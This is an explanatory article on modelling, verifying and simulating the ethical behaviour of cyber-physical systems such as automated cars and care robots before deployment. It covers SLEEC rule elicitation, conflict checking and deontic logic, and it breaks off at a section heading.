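# Modelling, optimising and simulating the ethical behaviour of cyber-physical systems before deployment

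## What is tested, and the steps of the work

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment. Examples include automated cars, modern airliners and robots that work beside people on factory floors. The glossary entry *cyber-physical systems* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes people among the interacting components, alongside the digital and physical ones. In *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Khargonekar and Sampath list applications from power grids to medicine and farming, and note that almost all closely involve people.

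A cyber-physical system that chooses its own actions affects the people near it. To find out before deployment whether it will behave ethically, engineers have to define ethical behaviour for that system, check the definition, and then test the system, mostly in simulation. Their methods come from moral philosophy, logic, software verification and vehicle testing.

### Three examples

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates an automated car coming up behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a rural road. The road has one 3.5-metre lane each way, a speed limit of 30 km/h and double solid lines that forbid overtaking. Nothing is coming the other way. The car can stay behind the cyclist or pass with a small, medium or large gap. A larger gap gives the cyclist more room but takes the car further over the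 lines.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid care robot that works with diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. The robot displays exercises, counts repetitions, brings meals that fit the diet plan and reads heart rate and glucose trends from each patient's smartwatch. Nine SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules constrain its behaviour. One of them covers a patient who is not exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each of these exceptions is a hedge clause, the "unless" part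 of a SLEEC rule.

The last example is a driverless train that detects a fire on board while it is in a tunnel. If it stops at once, the passengers have to find their way out through smoke. If it continues to the exit, the fire has time to spread through the coaches while the doors are shut. In *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021) simulated both choices and a third, stopping 300 metres beyond the tunnel.

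### Mission, safety and ethical conduct

The mission is the task the system exists to do, such as taking a passenger to work, guiding a patient through a training session, or carrying travellers along a line. Safety concerns whether anyone gets hurt in the process. Ethical conduct covers more than safety, including who bears the risk, whether the system asks permission before acting on someone's behalf, and how it uses what it learns about them.

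A car can pass a cyclist with less than a metre to spare and not hit them. The car completes its mission and no collision is logged, but the cyclist has borne most of the danger so that someone else could save a little time.

Common safety measures can miss unethical behaviour. In one simulation in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the automated vehicle under test follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The time to collision, meaning the time until the two would meet if neither changed course, is 3.2 seconds at the start. Several of the driving programs steer out to the side, and the time to collision with the cyclist rises to infinity, the best possible value, because the paths no longer meet. Yet the car is forcing an overtake on a narrow road, which violates ethical norms and ordinary courtesy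 and risks a crash with the cyclist or the oncoming traffic.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) tested a planner that can switch between the viewpoints of different road users. It found that the risk others face generally differs from the risk seen from the automated car. A car that minimises risk from its own viewpoint may therefore leave a cyclist worse off without its calculations showing this.

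A method that takes everyone's interests into account must still decide how to weight them. Suryana, Rahmani and their co-authors scored each manoeuvre for a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants room and dislikes having a car close behind. With equal weights, the tightest pass scored best and staying behind scored worst, but other weights changed the order. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists about a similar road. The specialists consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. Equal weighting is also an ethical choice, and probably not the one they would make.

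Researchers also differ on where safety ends and ethics begins. Trentesaux and Karnouskos treat safety as a key element of machine ethics, which in their view also includes privacy, politeness and altruism. De Sanctis and her co-authors have the robot's ordinary mission software, rather than the SLEEC rules, handle severe physical problems during exercise. Safety and ethics can hardly be separated in the burning train case, because the ethical question is where to stop so that the fewest people die.

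### Why the work comes before release

Cyber-physical systems can cause physical and often irreversible harm. Nobody can test the worst situations for real, such as by setting fire to an occupied train in a tunnel or passing a cyclist at smaller and smaller distances to find out where the danger begins. A human driver decides how to handle each awkward overtake as it happens, whereas the makers of an automated car fix the same trade-off in every vehicle that runs the software.

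Late discoveries are also harder to act on. Khargonekar and Sampath argue that ethical analysis should start in the early stages of a technology, and give the Boeing 737 Max as an example. They quote press reports that a senior engineer complained internally that the company had rejected a safety system to save money. He felt the system could have reduced risks that contributed to two fatal crashes. Before release, a developer can still cancel a system. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) counts cancellation as a valid result, for instance when stakeholders cannot agree on the rules or when the system is no longer useful without its objectionable capabilities.

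However, work before release cannot be complete. Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue that designers cannot list every combination of event and system state in advance, because they only partly know the open environment in which the machine works. This is one reason to keep enforcing the rules while the machine runs, as De Sanctis and her co-authors do.

Engineers of industrial systems took up these questions fairly late. Trentesaux and Rault (2017), in *Designing Ethical Cyber-Physical Industrial Systems*, found that the literature on ethics dealt mainly with robots and offered little on industrial systems. *Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Non-Military Cyber-Physical Systems* proposed adding "ethicality" to dependability studies, the established engineering work on whether a system can be relied upon. Progress was slow, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2020), in *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous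 Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, suggested that this was because engineering teams often saw ethics as an add-on. In 2021 they illustrated an "ethical controller" for such systems with simulations of the train and of a factory with two simultaneous fires.

*A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) applies the concern to general system design, requiring that a model of such a system support analysis of its compliance with ethical principles before, during and after operation. The two SLEEC papers of 2026 are more practical. Calinescu and his co-authors set out a process that leads from general principles to a verified machine. De Sanctis and her co-authors put the rules into running software, a stage they say earlier research had largely not addressed.

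### The concepts needed

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action by whether it follows a moral rule, such as the rule that a train with a fire on board must make an emergency stop. Outcome-based ethics, or consequentialism, judges an action by its foreseeable results, so the train should stop where the fewest people will die.

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, observe that rules are easy to program and explain, but that they ignore probabilities, can conflict, and have to cover every unusual case in advance. Calculating outcomes suits machines that already optimise and can take more of the situation into account, but it requires an estimate of harm for everyone involved and may permit sacrificing one person to benefit several. The two approaches can work together. As Trentesaux and Karnouskos note, "emergency stop in case of fire" does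 not mean "stop right now", so a system can follow the rule and compare outcomes to choose where to stop.

An obligation is something the system ought to bring about or avoid, though it may fail to do so. For example, the care robot ought to alert the nurse even when its network connection is down. A permission leaves the system free to act or not. Where the road markings allow overtaking, the car may pass the cyclist or stay behind.

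A Markov decision process, or MDP, models choices over time using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the cyclist example, the states could record whether the car is behind, alongside or ahead of the rider, and whether the opposite lane is clear. The actions would be "follow" and "pass". The probabilities would include the chance that the rider swerves, and the rewards would favour progress and penalise getting close to the rider. A policy is a rule, often learned, for choosing an action in each state, such as "pass when the opposite lane is clear, otherwise follow".

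Model checking automatically searches every behaviour of a model or program for one that breaks a stated property. An engineer might use it to check whether a care robot can ever take more than four minutes to call for help after someone falls.

Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. Suppose a close pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury with a severity of 50, and a wide pass has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a head-on crash with a severity of 100. Both have a risk of 0.005, but that number alone does not show that the close pass endangers the rider while the wide pass endangers the people in two cars.

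### The steps in order

The work has seven steps. The table uses three further terms. The decision layer is the part of the software that chooses among possible actions, above the part that controls motors and brakes. An ethical cost function assigns each candidate action a number for how ethically bad it is. A scenario is a situation in which the system runs, described by its road, people, objects and starting conditions.

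| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State the norms | Principles, laws, the mission, a list of what the system can sense and do | Written rules with their exceptions |
| Check the norms | The rules in a formal language | Conflicts and gaps, then corrected rules |
| Check the decision program | The corrected rules and a model of the decision layer | A proof of compliance, or a counterexample |
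| Optimise | The choices that the rules leave open, with an ethical cost function or rewards | A motion planner or a policy |
| Build scenarios | The rules, traffic or incident data, suspected weak points | A set of situations to run |
| Score the runs | Records of the system's behaviour in those situations | Measurements for each rule and each person affected |
| Judge the simulation | The scores and observations from the real world | A view of how far the scores can be trusted |

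Calinescu and his co-authors use a home-care robot as their example for the first three steps. Their starting rules require the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm and within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the fallen person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

Formal checking exposed two faults in the rules. If someone has fallen and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, one rule requires a call that another forbids. The robot could also never call for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. The repair limits the ban on calling to one minute and applies it only to a responsive person. The robot therefore needs a way to detect responsiveness, so the engineers have to return to the list of capabilities after checking the rules.

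A program can be faulty even when the rules it is meant to follow are sound. In one candidate design, the robot finished its current task before dealing with an emergency. The model checker returned a sequence of events in which a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and more than four minutes pass before the call for help. Engineers can work directly from such a counterexample because it contains the exact order of events that leads to the failure.

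The process that Calinescu and his co-authors propose ends with formal verification. They suggest detailed simulation as an aid, but leave formally linking such simulations to the rules for further research. The later steps in the table come mostly from separate work on driving, so an engineer who wants the whole sequence has to combine them with the earlier steps.

### Proof, simulated measurement and observation

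A proof about a model covers every behaviour of that model, including ones that no tester would have thought of, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. If the home-care robot's model contains a variable for "the person assents", a proof can establish what the robot does for each value of that variable, but not whether the speech recogniser hears the person correctly.

A measurement in simulation describes runs in a virtual test environment, which consists of the simulator and its models of sensors, vehicles and people. For the train with 90 passengers, Trentesaux and Karnouskos report 27 casualties after an immediate stop, 6 after a stop at the end of the tunnel and 7 after a stop 300 metres further on. They describe their models of fire and human behaviour as very simple, and they count a passenger as dead once the temperature passes a threshold. The drop from 27 casualties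 to 6 is a fair reason to doubt the rule of stopping immediately, but they report only one simulation for each stopping place, so the difference between 6 and 7 is too small to show which of the two later stops is better.

De Sanctis and her co-authors ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcement software selected the expected obligation in all of them. The test program supplied the conditions directly, in place of the robot's own perception, and the expected answers followed from the same rules that the software enforces. The tests therefore show that the software carries out its rules, but not that the robot can recognise a patient in difficulty or that the rules are good ones. The team consulted four experts separately about the quality of the rules. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which confirms that the software can control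 one.

Researchers can also observe real traffic, which needs no simulator. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) recorded 315 vehicles overtaking a bicycle in city traffic and measured the passing distance for 96 of them. The mean was 169 cm and the smallest 88 cm, and 32 of the 96 passed at less than five feet (152 cm), a common legal minimum. The sensor captured only vehicles within its range, so wide passes are probably missing, and the true share of close passes is likely to be lower than the third found among measured vehicles. The 32 known close passes are about a tenth of all 315 events. An engineer can use these distances to check whether simulated drivers pass bicycles as real ones do, but not to decide how much room an automated car ought to leave, because what drivers usually do may be unfair to the cyclist.

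## Deciding what conduct to require and writing it as rules

To decide how much room a car ought to give a cyclist, engineers can draw on law and official codes, public surveys, or structured discussion with experts and the people the system will affect. Records of how people drive do not show how much room they ought to give. Once engineers have chosen a norm, they have to word it precisely enough for a program to apply, and they can get the wording wrong even when everyone agrees on the aim.

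### Law and official codes

Some norms bind developers regardless of anyone's preferences. For their home-care robot, Calinescu and colleagues treat the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation as mandatory, and add guidance from British regulators such as the Care Quality Commission. Law has public authority and courts can enforce it, but most of it assumes a human agent. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2018), a collection of scientists' comments on a survey about driverless cars, the legal scholar Colin Gavaghan notes that the law tends to forgive drivers who react instinctively in a sudden emergency. A manufacturer that programs the reaction long beforehand can hardly claim the same excuse.

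Official codes set rules for the machine itself. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued the first such code for automated driving in 2017. According to the transport researcher Hussein Dia, in the same collection, it prohibits any distinction between people by personal features such as age. It leaves unclear whether a car may sacrifice a few people to spare many.

A programmer can obey the ban by keeping age out of the car's decision, but some age groups may still be at greater risk. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. To correct this, engineers have to take age into account when they train and test the car, by labelling children as such in the training data and measuring detection separately for different groups.

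In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on automated vehicles, covering road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. One is to redress inequalities in vulnerability between road users. This favours the cyclist over the car's passenger but sets no passing distance. Calinescu and his co-authors see the same difficulty in UNESCO's principle of "human oversight and determination", which a developer must translate separately for a dressing robot, a car or a diagnostic system.

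### Surveys of the public and the Moral Machine

A survey can consult far more people than a commission can. The best-known one on this subject is the Moral Machine, a website on which Iyad Rahwan and his colleagues asked visitors what an automated car should do in an unavoidable accident. The car can stay in its lane or swerve into the other, and each choice endangers a different combination of passengers and pedestrians. The team published its results in 2018, after collecting almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

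Across the world, respondents tended to spare more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and humans over animals. The strength of these preferences varied between three clusters of countries:

- The Western cluster takes in North America and many European countries.
- In the Eastern cluster, which includes many countries in the Far East, the preference for the young was weaker and the preference for people of high status stronger.
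- In the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America and countries with French influence, respondents had a stronger preference for saving women and fit people, and a much weaker one for saving humans over pets.

Respondents from countries with greater income inequality were also more likely to take social status into account.

The survey's forty million decisions are not a representative sample. Too few people in African countries took part for a distinct African cluster to emerge. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Scimex that he had deliberately chosen to kill as many people as possible in his answers, and that as far as he knew the researchers had not filtered them out.

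Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more basic objection in 2020. The Moral Machine makes respondents choose between two groups, so they cannot answer that the car should treat both equally. When Bigman and Gray added that option in their own study of fewer than 1,000 participants, the share preferring to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Preferences based on other personal characteristics fell similarly. A policymaker who relied on the forced choices would have attributed to the public a prejudice that most of these participants did not express when they could choose equal treatment.

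Accounts differ on what the same study found about saving the larger group. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, report that 81.6% still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the supplementary material and reads it as showing the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equality and 17.9% wanting to save more lives. If he is right, the study undermines even the most widely shared preference in the Moral Machine data.

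Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2020) answered the objection in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* by citing work on conjoint analysis, which varies several attributes at once and estimates how much each one affects the choice. In this method, forcing a choice does not in itself create a preference, because people who are indifferent to status will save the high-status person about half the time and the estimated effect of status will be close to zero. This is a fair defence for people who really are indifferent, but a weaker one for respondents who think status should not count but use it to decide because they have no way to say so. The fall from 79.7% to 12.7% suggests that there are many such respondents.

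Even a flawless survey would only show what people prefer, and a majority can prefer something unjust. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, says the team included social status partly to expose the limits of using such experiments for policy. The preference for sparing the young also conflicts with the German code's ban on distinctions by age. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane have proposed a way of combining public preferences with moral theories. They first filter out preferences that stem from bias or poor survey design, then give a policy more support the better it fits both the remaining preferences and serious moral theories. Hölzer objects that the version Paulo and Kirchmair adopt largely fails to specify how to balance the two.

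There is also a practical obstacle. Current vehicles cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Most of the preferences in the survey therefore concern facts that the car does not have. Surveys are more useful for finding out where the public would reject a proposed rule than for writing one. (Whether such dilemmas make good test cases is a separate matter, which belongs with the building of scenarios.)

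### From principle to rule

To elicit rules, developers and stakeholders start from a particular machine and consider what could go wrong when it does its job. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced the SLEEC method for this in 2022. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, summarise it as a loop of identifying the principles and what the system can do, drafting a rule, looking for conflicts, and revising the rule until none remain.

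The rehabilitation robot's rule for starting a session illustrates the loop. Privacy, one of the principles, is too abstract to program, so the team needs what Calinescu and his co-authors call a proxy, a concrete condition or action that stands in for the principle. A closed door can serve as a proxy for privacy, and the robot can close one. The first draft of the rule only has the robot greet a patient who is ready and start the session. To account for privacy, the team adds a hedge clause that has the robot close the door first if the patient cares about privacy. This raises a new concern, because exercise in a hot, closed room can be harmful, so the team adds another clause that has the robot ask permission to leave the door open when the room is too warm.

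The warm-room clause came from interviews with experts. In an earlier draft, De Sanctis and colleagues used the last clause for patients in physical discomfort. One expert suggested revising it and another refined it, which also led to two supplementary rules. Under the first, the session starts if the patient agrees to an open door. Under the second, if the patient refuses and the room is too warm, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not take place.

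A system's capabilities can create ethical concerns as well as resolve them. For example, a camera that lets a robot detect a fall also films visitors. Calinescu and his co-authors therefore have developers remove capabilities that cause ethical problems and add any that the rules turn out to require.

The great advantage of this approach is that it produces instructions for a specific machine and gives the reasons for them. Its weakness is that the result depends on which few people decide. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define what Calinescu's home-care robot would do. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, recruited by convenience, reviewed the rehabilitation rules. They could judge whether a rule was well formed, but patients and nurses might have raised different concerns. The work is also slow. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024)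 spent about 140 hours developing, collecting and evaluating the nine sets of rules in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*.

Once a rule is stable, the team writes it in a restricted language close to English. One of the home-care robot's rules reads:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

Names starting with a capital letter refer to events, which happen at an instant, and those starting with a small letter refer to measures, which the system can read whenever it needs them. De Sanctis and her co-authors use a similar form and add a scope, such as "training time", outside which the rule does not apply. They also allow delays and fallbacks. For example, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot gently wakes them within five minutes or, if that fails, alerts a nurse.

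Troquard and his co-authors argue that "unless" in a rule removes a duty but does not impose a ban. On this reading, "Open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot to open them in front of an undressed user, although it sounds as if it does. It also leaves open what the robot should do instead. This is why a hedge clause normally continues with "in which case" and a response, and why a ban has to be written explicitly.

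### Which clause wins

The robot's exercise rule has hedge clauses in a fixed order: too few repetitions, earlier encouragement, and then physical problems. Several of these conditions can hold at once.

Troquard and colleagues translate such a rule into a chain. Let C₀ be the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ to C₃ the conditions of the hedge clauses in order, and O₀ to O₃ the corresponding responses:

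- C₀ and not C₁ → O₀ (show the next exercise)
- C₀ and C₁ and not C₂ → O₁ (encourage)
- C₀ and C₁ and C₂ and not C₃ → O₂ (ask)
- C₀ and C₁ and C₂ and C₃ → O₃ (alert the nurse)

In this reading, a clause takes effect only if the conditions of all the clauses before it also hold. De Sanctis and her co-authors program their robot this way. Troquard and his co-authors mention another way of bracketing the clauses, in which the last condition that holds decides the response, regardless of the earlier ones. Calinescu and his co-authors' description of their own rule language seems to fit this second reading. The two readings agree in simple cases but differ in some important ones.

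| The patient has stopped and… | Chain | Last true condition |
|---|---|---|
| finished the repetitions | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| did too few | Encourage | Encourage |
| did too few, after encouragement | Ask | Ask |
| did too few, after encouragement, and is in pain | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |
| did too few, has had no encouragement, and is in pain | Encourage | Alert nurse |
| finished the repetitions and is in pain | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
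| finished the repetitions after encouragement | Next exercise | Ask |

Under the chain, a patient who completes every repetition but is in pain gets another exercise a minute later. A patient who stops early because of pain is first encouraged to carry on. De Sanctis and her co-authors defend this order as proportionate because it lets the robot distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts the session. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary mission software. That defence covers emergencies, but not the patient with a moderately sore knee who has done everything the robot asked. The second reading protects this patient, with the minor drawback that the robot asks an unnecessary question of someone who needed encouragement and then finished.

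Reversing the clauses, so that pain comes first, then earlier encouragement, then too few repetitions, gives much worse results. Under the chain, a patient without pain always gets the next exercise, however few repetitions they did, while a patient who is in pain, has already been encouraged and did too few repetitions gets more encouragement. Under the second reading, the robot repeatedly encourages anyone who did too few repetitions, even if they are in pain. The wording of each clause is unchanged, so a stakeholder who approves each clause separately has not yet approved the rule.

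### Checking a set of rules

One obvious repair is to give pain a rule of its own. This can create a new problem, as two invented rules show:

`A: when StoppedEarly then Encourage within 1 minute`

`B: when PainReported then not Encourage within 10 minutes`

If a patient reports pain and stops early three minutes later, rule A requires encouragement by the fourth minute and rule B forbids it until the tenth, so the robot has to break one of them. If the patient stops nine and a half minutes after reporting pain, the robot can obey both by waiting until the ten minutes are over. The rules conflict only when the whole period in which the robot must act lies within the period in which it must not. Reviewers can easily miss this because each rule is sensible and on most days the two don't conflict. Adding the hedge clause `unless painReported then AlertNurse` to rule A removes the conflict.

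Feng and colleagues built a tool that checks for such conflicts and several other faults. They describe a possible history of the system as a trace, a timed list of events together with the values of the measures. L(R) is the set of all traces that obey every rule in the set R. Checking for most of the faults then means checking whether some set of traces is empty.

| Fault | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
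| Conflict in every situation | No trace in L(R) triggers the rule | One rule has the robot open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 minutes |
| Conflict in some situations | After some history that breaks no rule, every continuation breaks one | Rules A and B above |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule adds no traces to L(R) | The robot must signal at once on a request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, so a rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing |
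| Over-restriction | L(R) contains no trace with a behaviour that the system needs | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay with the person for 30 minutes |
| Insufficiency | L(R) contains a trace with a harmful behaviour | The rules remove the duty to open the curtains on an undressed user, but do not forbid opening them |

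The tool translates the rules into first-order logic and passes them to a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. To test whether a rule is redundant, for instance, the tool keeps the other rules and adds the statement that someone breaks this one. If no trace fits, the rule is redundant because the others already guarantee it. The checker then supplies a proof, which the tool uses to find the words in the rules responsible for the problem. If a rule is missing, the checker finds a trace in which the robot obeys every existing rule and the harm still happens.

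Feng and his co-authors applied the tool to nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone, a factory robot and an automated car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others had written 233 rules for them, between 15 and 39 per system. Each set took roughly 20 to 50 seconds to check on a laptop. The itemised results contain 68 faults (20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency), although the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed a further six warnings as spurious.

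The stakeholders had already reviewed and agreed these rules by hand. More than half of the faults were missing rules, and the most common repair was to add one. The conflicts typically depended on two or three measures out of 20 or more, which helps to explain why the manual review missed them. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the study, though they worked separately from those who built the tool.

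Rules that pass the tool's checks may still have problems. The tool can miss some conflicts that arise indirectly through a series of rules, and it tests only for harms that someone has thought of and written down. It also treats event names as unrelated unless told otherwise, so it would accept one rule that requires the robot to open a door and another that requires it to close the door at the same time. De Sanctis and her co-authors handle this by stating that the robot may never have both duties at once.

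Since 2024, researchers have worked mainly on making the results understandable to people without technical training. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) removed more than 80% of the measure values from the conflict reports because they were irrelevant to the conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version than with the old one, though part of the gain came from automatic completion of rule text. When a rule is missing, the tool now lists existing rules that involve the same events. This list helped participants when it had three rules, but with nine it was no more useful than reading the whole set.

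Language models have also been used to help debug rules. An older checking method compares rules in pairs and returns only a sequence of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that gives this sequence to a language model, along with the rules, their formal meaning and a description of the system. The language model explains in ordinary language what situation causes the conflict and suggests two repairs. People still write the rules, and a conventional model checker still determines whether a conflict remains.

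In a small trial, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. With the language model, both groups repaired all four, one of them in half the time. Without it, both ran out of time after repairing two. Both groups did the assisted task first, so practice should have helped them in the unaided one, which makes the result more convincing. However, fatigue could have slowed them in the unaided task, and each group worked on a different system's rules in each task. Participants also reported that some suggestions had faulty syntax. The trial measured whether the conflicts disappeared, but not whether the repaired rules were ethically better. A group in a hurry can remove a conflict by accepting a suggestion that deletes the more important duty.

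### Vague words, disagreement and wrong rules

The final curtain rule studied by Troquard and his co-authors has a second exception, under which the robot opens the curtains even for an undressed user who is "highly distressed". The logic treats distress as a variable that is either true or false, but the robot has to set that variable using some combination of camera, microphone and software, and it will sometimes be wrong. A missed case leaves a distressed person in a room with the curtains closed, and a false alarm exposes an undressed person to the street.

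Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 undressed users who ask for open curtains are highly distressed, and that the detector recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 people correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three quarters of the times the robot uses this exception, it will expose someone who was not highly distressed. The stakeholders who approved the exception probably did not expect this, and they cannot judge the exception without knowing the detector's error rates.

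Some words are easier to define. De Sanctis and her co-authors count a room as "too warm" at 26 °C or above. Temperature is easy to measure, but the choice of threshold is a value judgement, because a frail patient may suffer at 25 °C. Someone must also decide how long consent remains valid. Calinescu and his co-authors note that it may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot updates its readings many times a second.

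Stakeholders may also disagree about what the machine should do, though some disagreements make no difference to its behaviour. The reviewers argued over whether the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent serves the patient's autonomy or only a legal requirement, but the rehabilitation robot refuses to share the data either way. Other disagreements do affect the rule. If a patient asks for food outside the diet plan, the robot by default explains why they should keep to the diet and delivers the planned meal. De Sanctis and her co-authors record that the patient loses some autonomy and dignity for the sake of their health. A different group could reasonably decide the other way, and they could at least see from the record which values the rule compromises.

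One solution is to make the individual's preference a condition in the rule. The robot closes the door for patients who care about privacy, and stops encouraging those who prefer to exercise in silence. This works when the person who states the preference also bears most of the consequences, but not on the road, where a passenger who prefers speed would be choosing how much risk a cyclist faces. The regional differences in the Moral Machine data raise the same problem for whole countries, and Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would need a different version of the car for each. Calinescu and his co-authors call for methods of deliberating over such disagreements, with formal criteria for when to stop, and list this among the open problems.

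A set of rules can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. The published rule about the warm room ends with the exception "unless permission was not asked in which case do nothing". Taken literally, this means the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked, so a patient who wants privacy in a hot room would wait for a question that never comes. The intended wording was presumably "already asked", and the error may exist only in the printed table. A check for conflicting duties would miss it because no two duties conflict. A test that sets the conditions at random could miss it too, because it will sometimes mark permission as already asked, and the robot will then appear to ask at the right moment. Someone has to follow the rule from the first greeting, as a patient would experience it, to notice that the session never starts.

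## Stating obligations in logic and deriving what follows from them

The checks on the care robots' rules search for histories in which the machine obeys every rule. Once a robot has broken a rule, they don't determine what it should do unless the rules include a fallback, such as alerting a nurse when a patient does not wake up. Deontic logic can describe a machine that has failed in its duty and derive new duties from a statement of which outcomes are better. Ernst Mally published an early system in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern subject in 1951. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) applies a later version to automated cars.

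### Why temporal logic fails for duties

Engineers who verify control software mostly use temporal logic, which describes how events unfold. Its operator □ means "now and at every future moment". If p stands for "the car is in its lane", then □p means that the car always stays in its lane, not that it ought to.

In temporal logic, however, □p implies p. If □ meant "obligatory", then "the car ought to be in its lane" would imply that the car is in its lane, and no machine could ever breach a duty. The logic also could not describe what should happen after a breach. "The car ought to be in its lane, and it is not" would become □p and not-p, which is a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction. An engineer could then derive both that the car should return to its lane and that it should accelerate towards an oncoming lorry.

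Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want a logic that distinguishes four statements:

- The car will change lanes, perhaps because it skids.
- The car can change lanes, though it may never do so.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes, so its own action ensures the change.
- The car ought to change lanes, whether or not it does.

### From a tree of futures to an "ought"

They chose Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in 2001. It represents time as a tree that branches wherever more than one future is possible. Each point on the tree is a moment, and a history is a complete path that starts at the root and continues forever.

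In this logic, an action is a set of histories. When a car brakes, it rules out some histories, and braking is the set of those that remain. The actions available at a moment divide all the histories through that moment into non-overlapping sets. The agent chooses the set, while chance and other agents determine which history in it comes about.

An agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history its action allows. If a car brakes and does not crash, but another car could still have hit it, the car has not seen to it that there is no collision. A stricter "deliberative" version also requires that A could have been false, so an agent does not count as bringing about something that would have happened anyway.

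The designer supplies a value function, which gives each history a number. One action dominates another if, whatever the other agents do at that moment, each of its histories is worth at least as much as each history of the other action, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. Obligation then has a short definition:

*The agent ought to see to it that A if A is true in every history of every optimal action.*

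A is permitted if the agent has no obligation to see to it that A is false. In other words, at least one optimal action leaves A possible.

Suppose a car is following another and can either brake or keep its speed.

| Action | The car ahead drives on | The car ahead stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 8, no collision | 7, no collision |
| Keep speed | 6, no collision | 0, collision |

The worse result of braking, 7, is better than the best result of keeping speed, 6, so braking dominates and is the only optimal action. Neither history under braking contains a collision, so the car ought to see to it that it does not collide. This duty follows from the values, without the designer having written a rule against collisions.

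Suppose the designer raises the 6 to 10, the value of keeping speed when the car ahead drives on, perhaps to reward punctuality. Keeping speed is then better if the car ahead drives on (10 to 8), but braking is better if it stops (7 to 0). Neither action dominates, so both are optimal. Keeping speed has a history that ends in a collision, so the obligation to avoid collision disappears, and a car that keeps its speed and crashes has breached no duty.

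The same method also derives the duties that follow a breach. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) describes a car behind a slower one that can stay in its lane or pull out into the opposite lane and risk a head-on crash. Every history in which it stays is worth more than every history in which it pulls out, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it reaches a new moment with new choices. Remaining in the opposite lane now leads to a collision, so the best histories are those in which the car goes back, and it ought to do so within two time steps. In pure temporal logic, a designer would have to foresee the breach and write a separate rule for it.

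### Choosing the values

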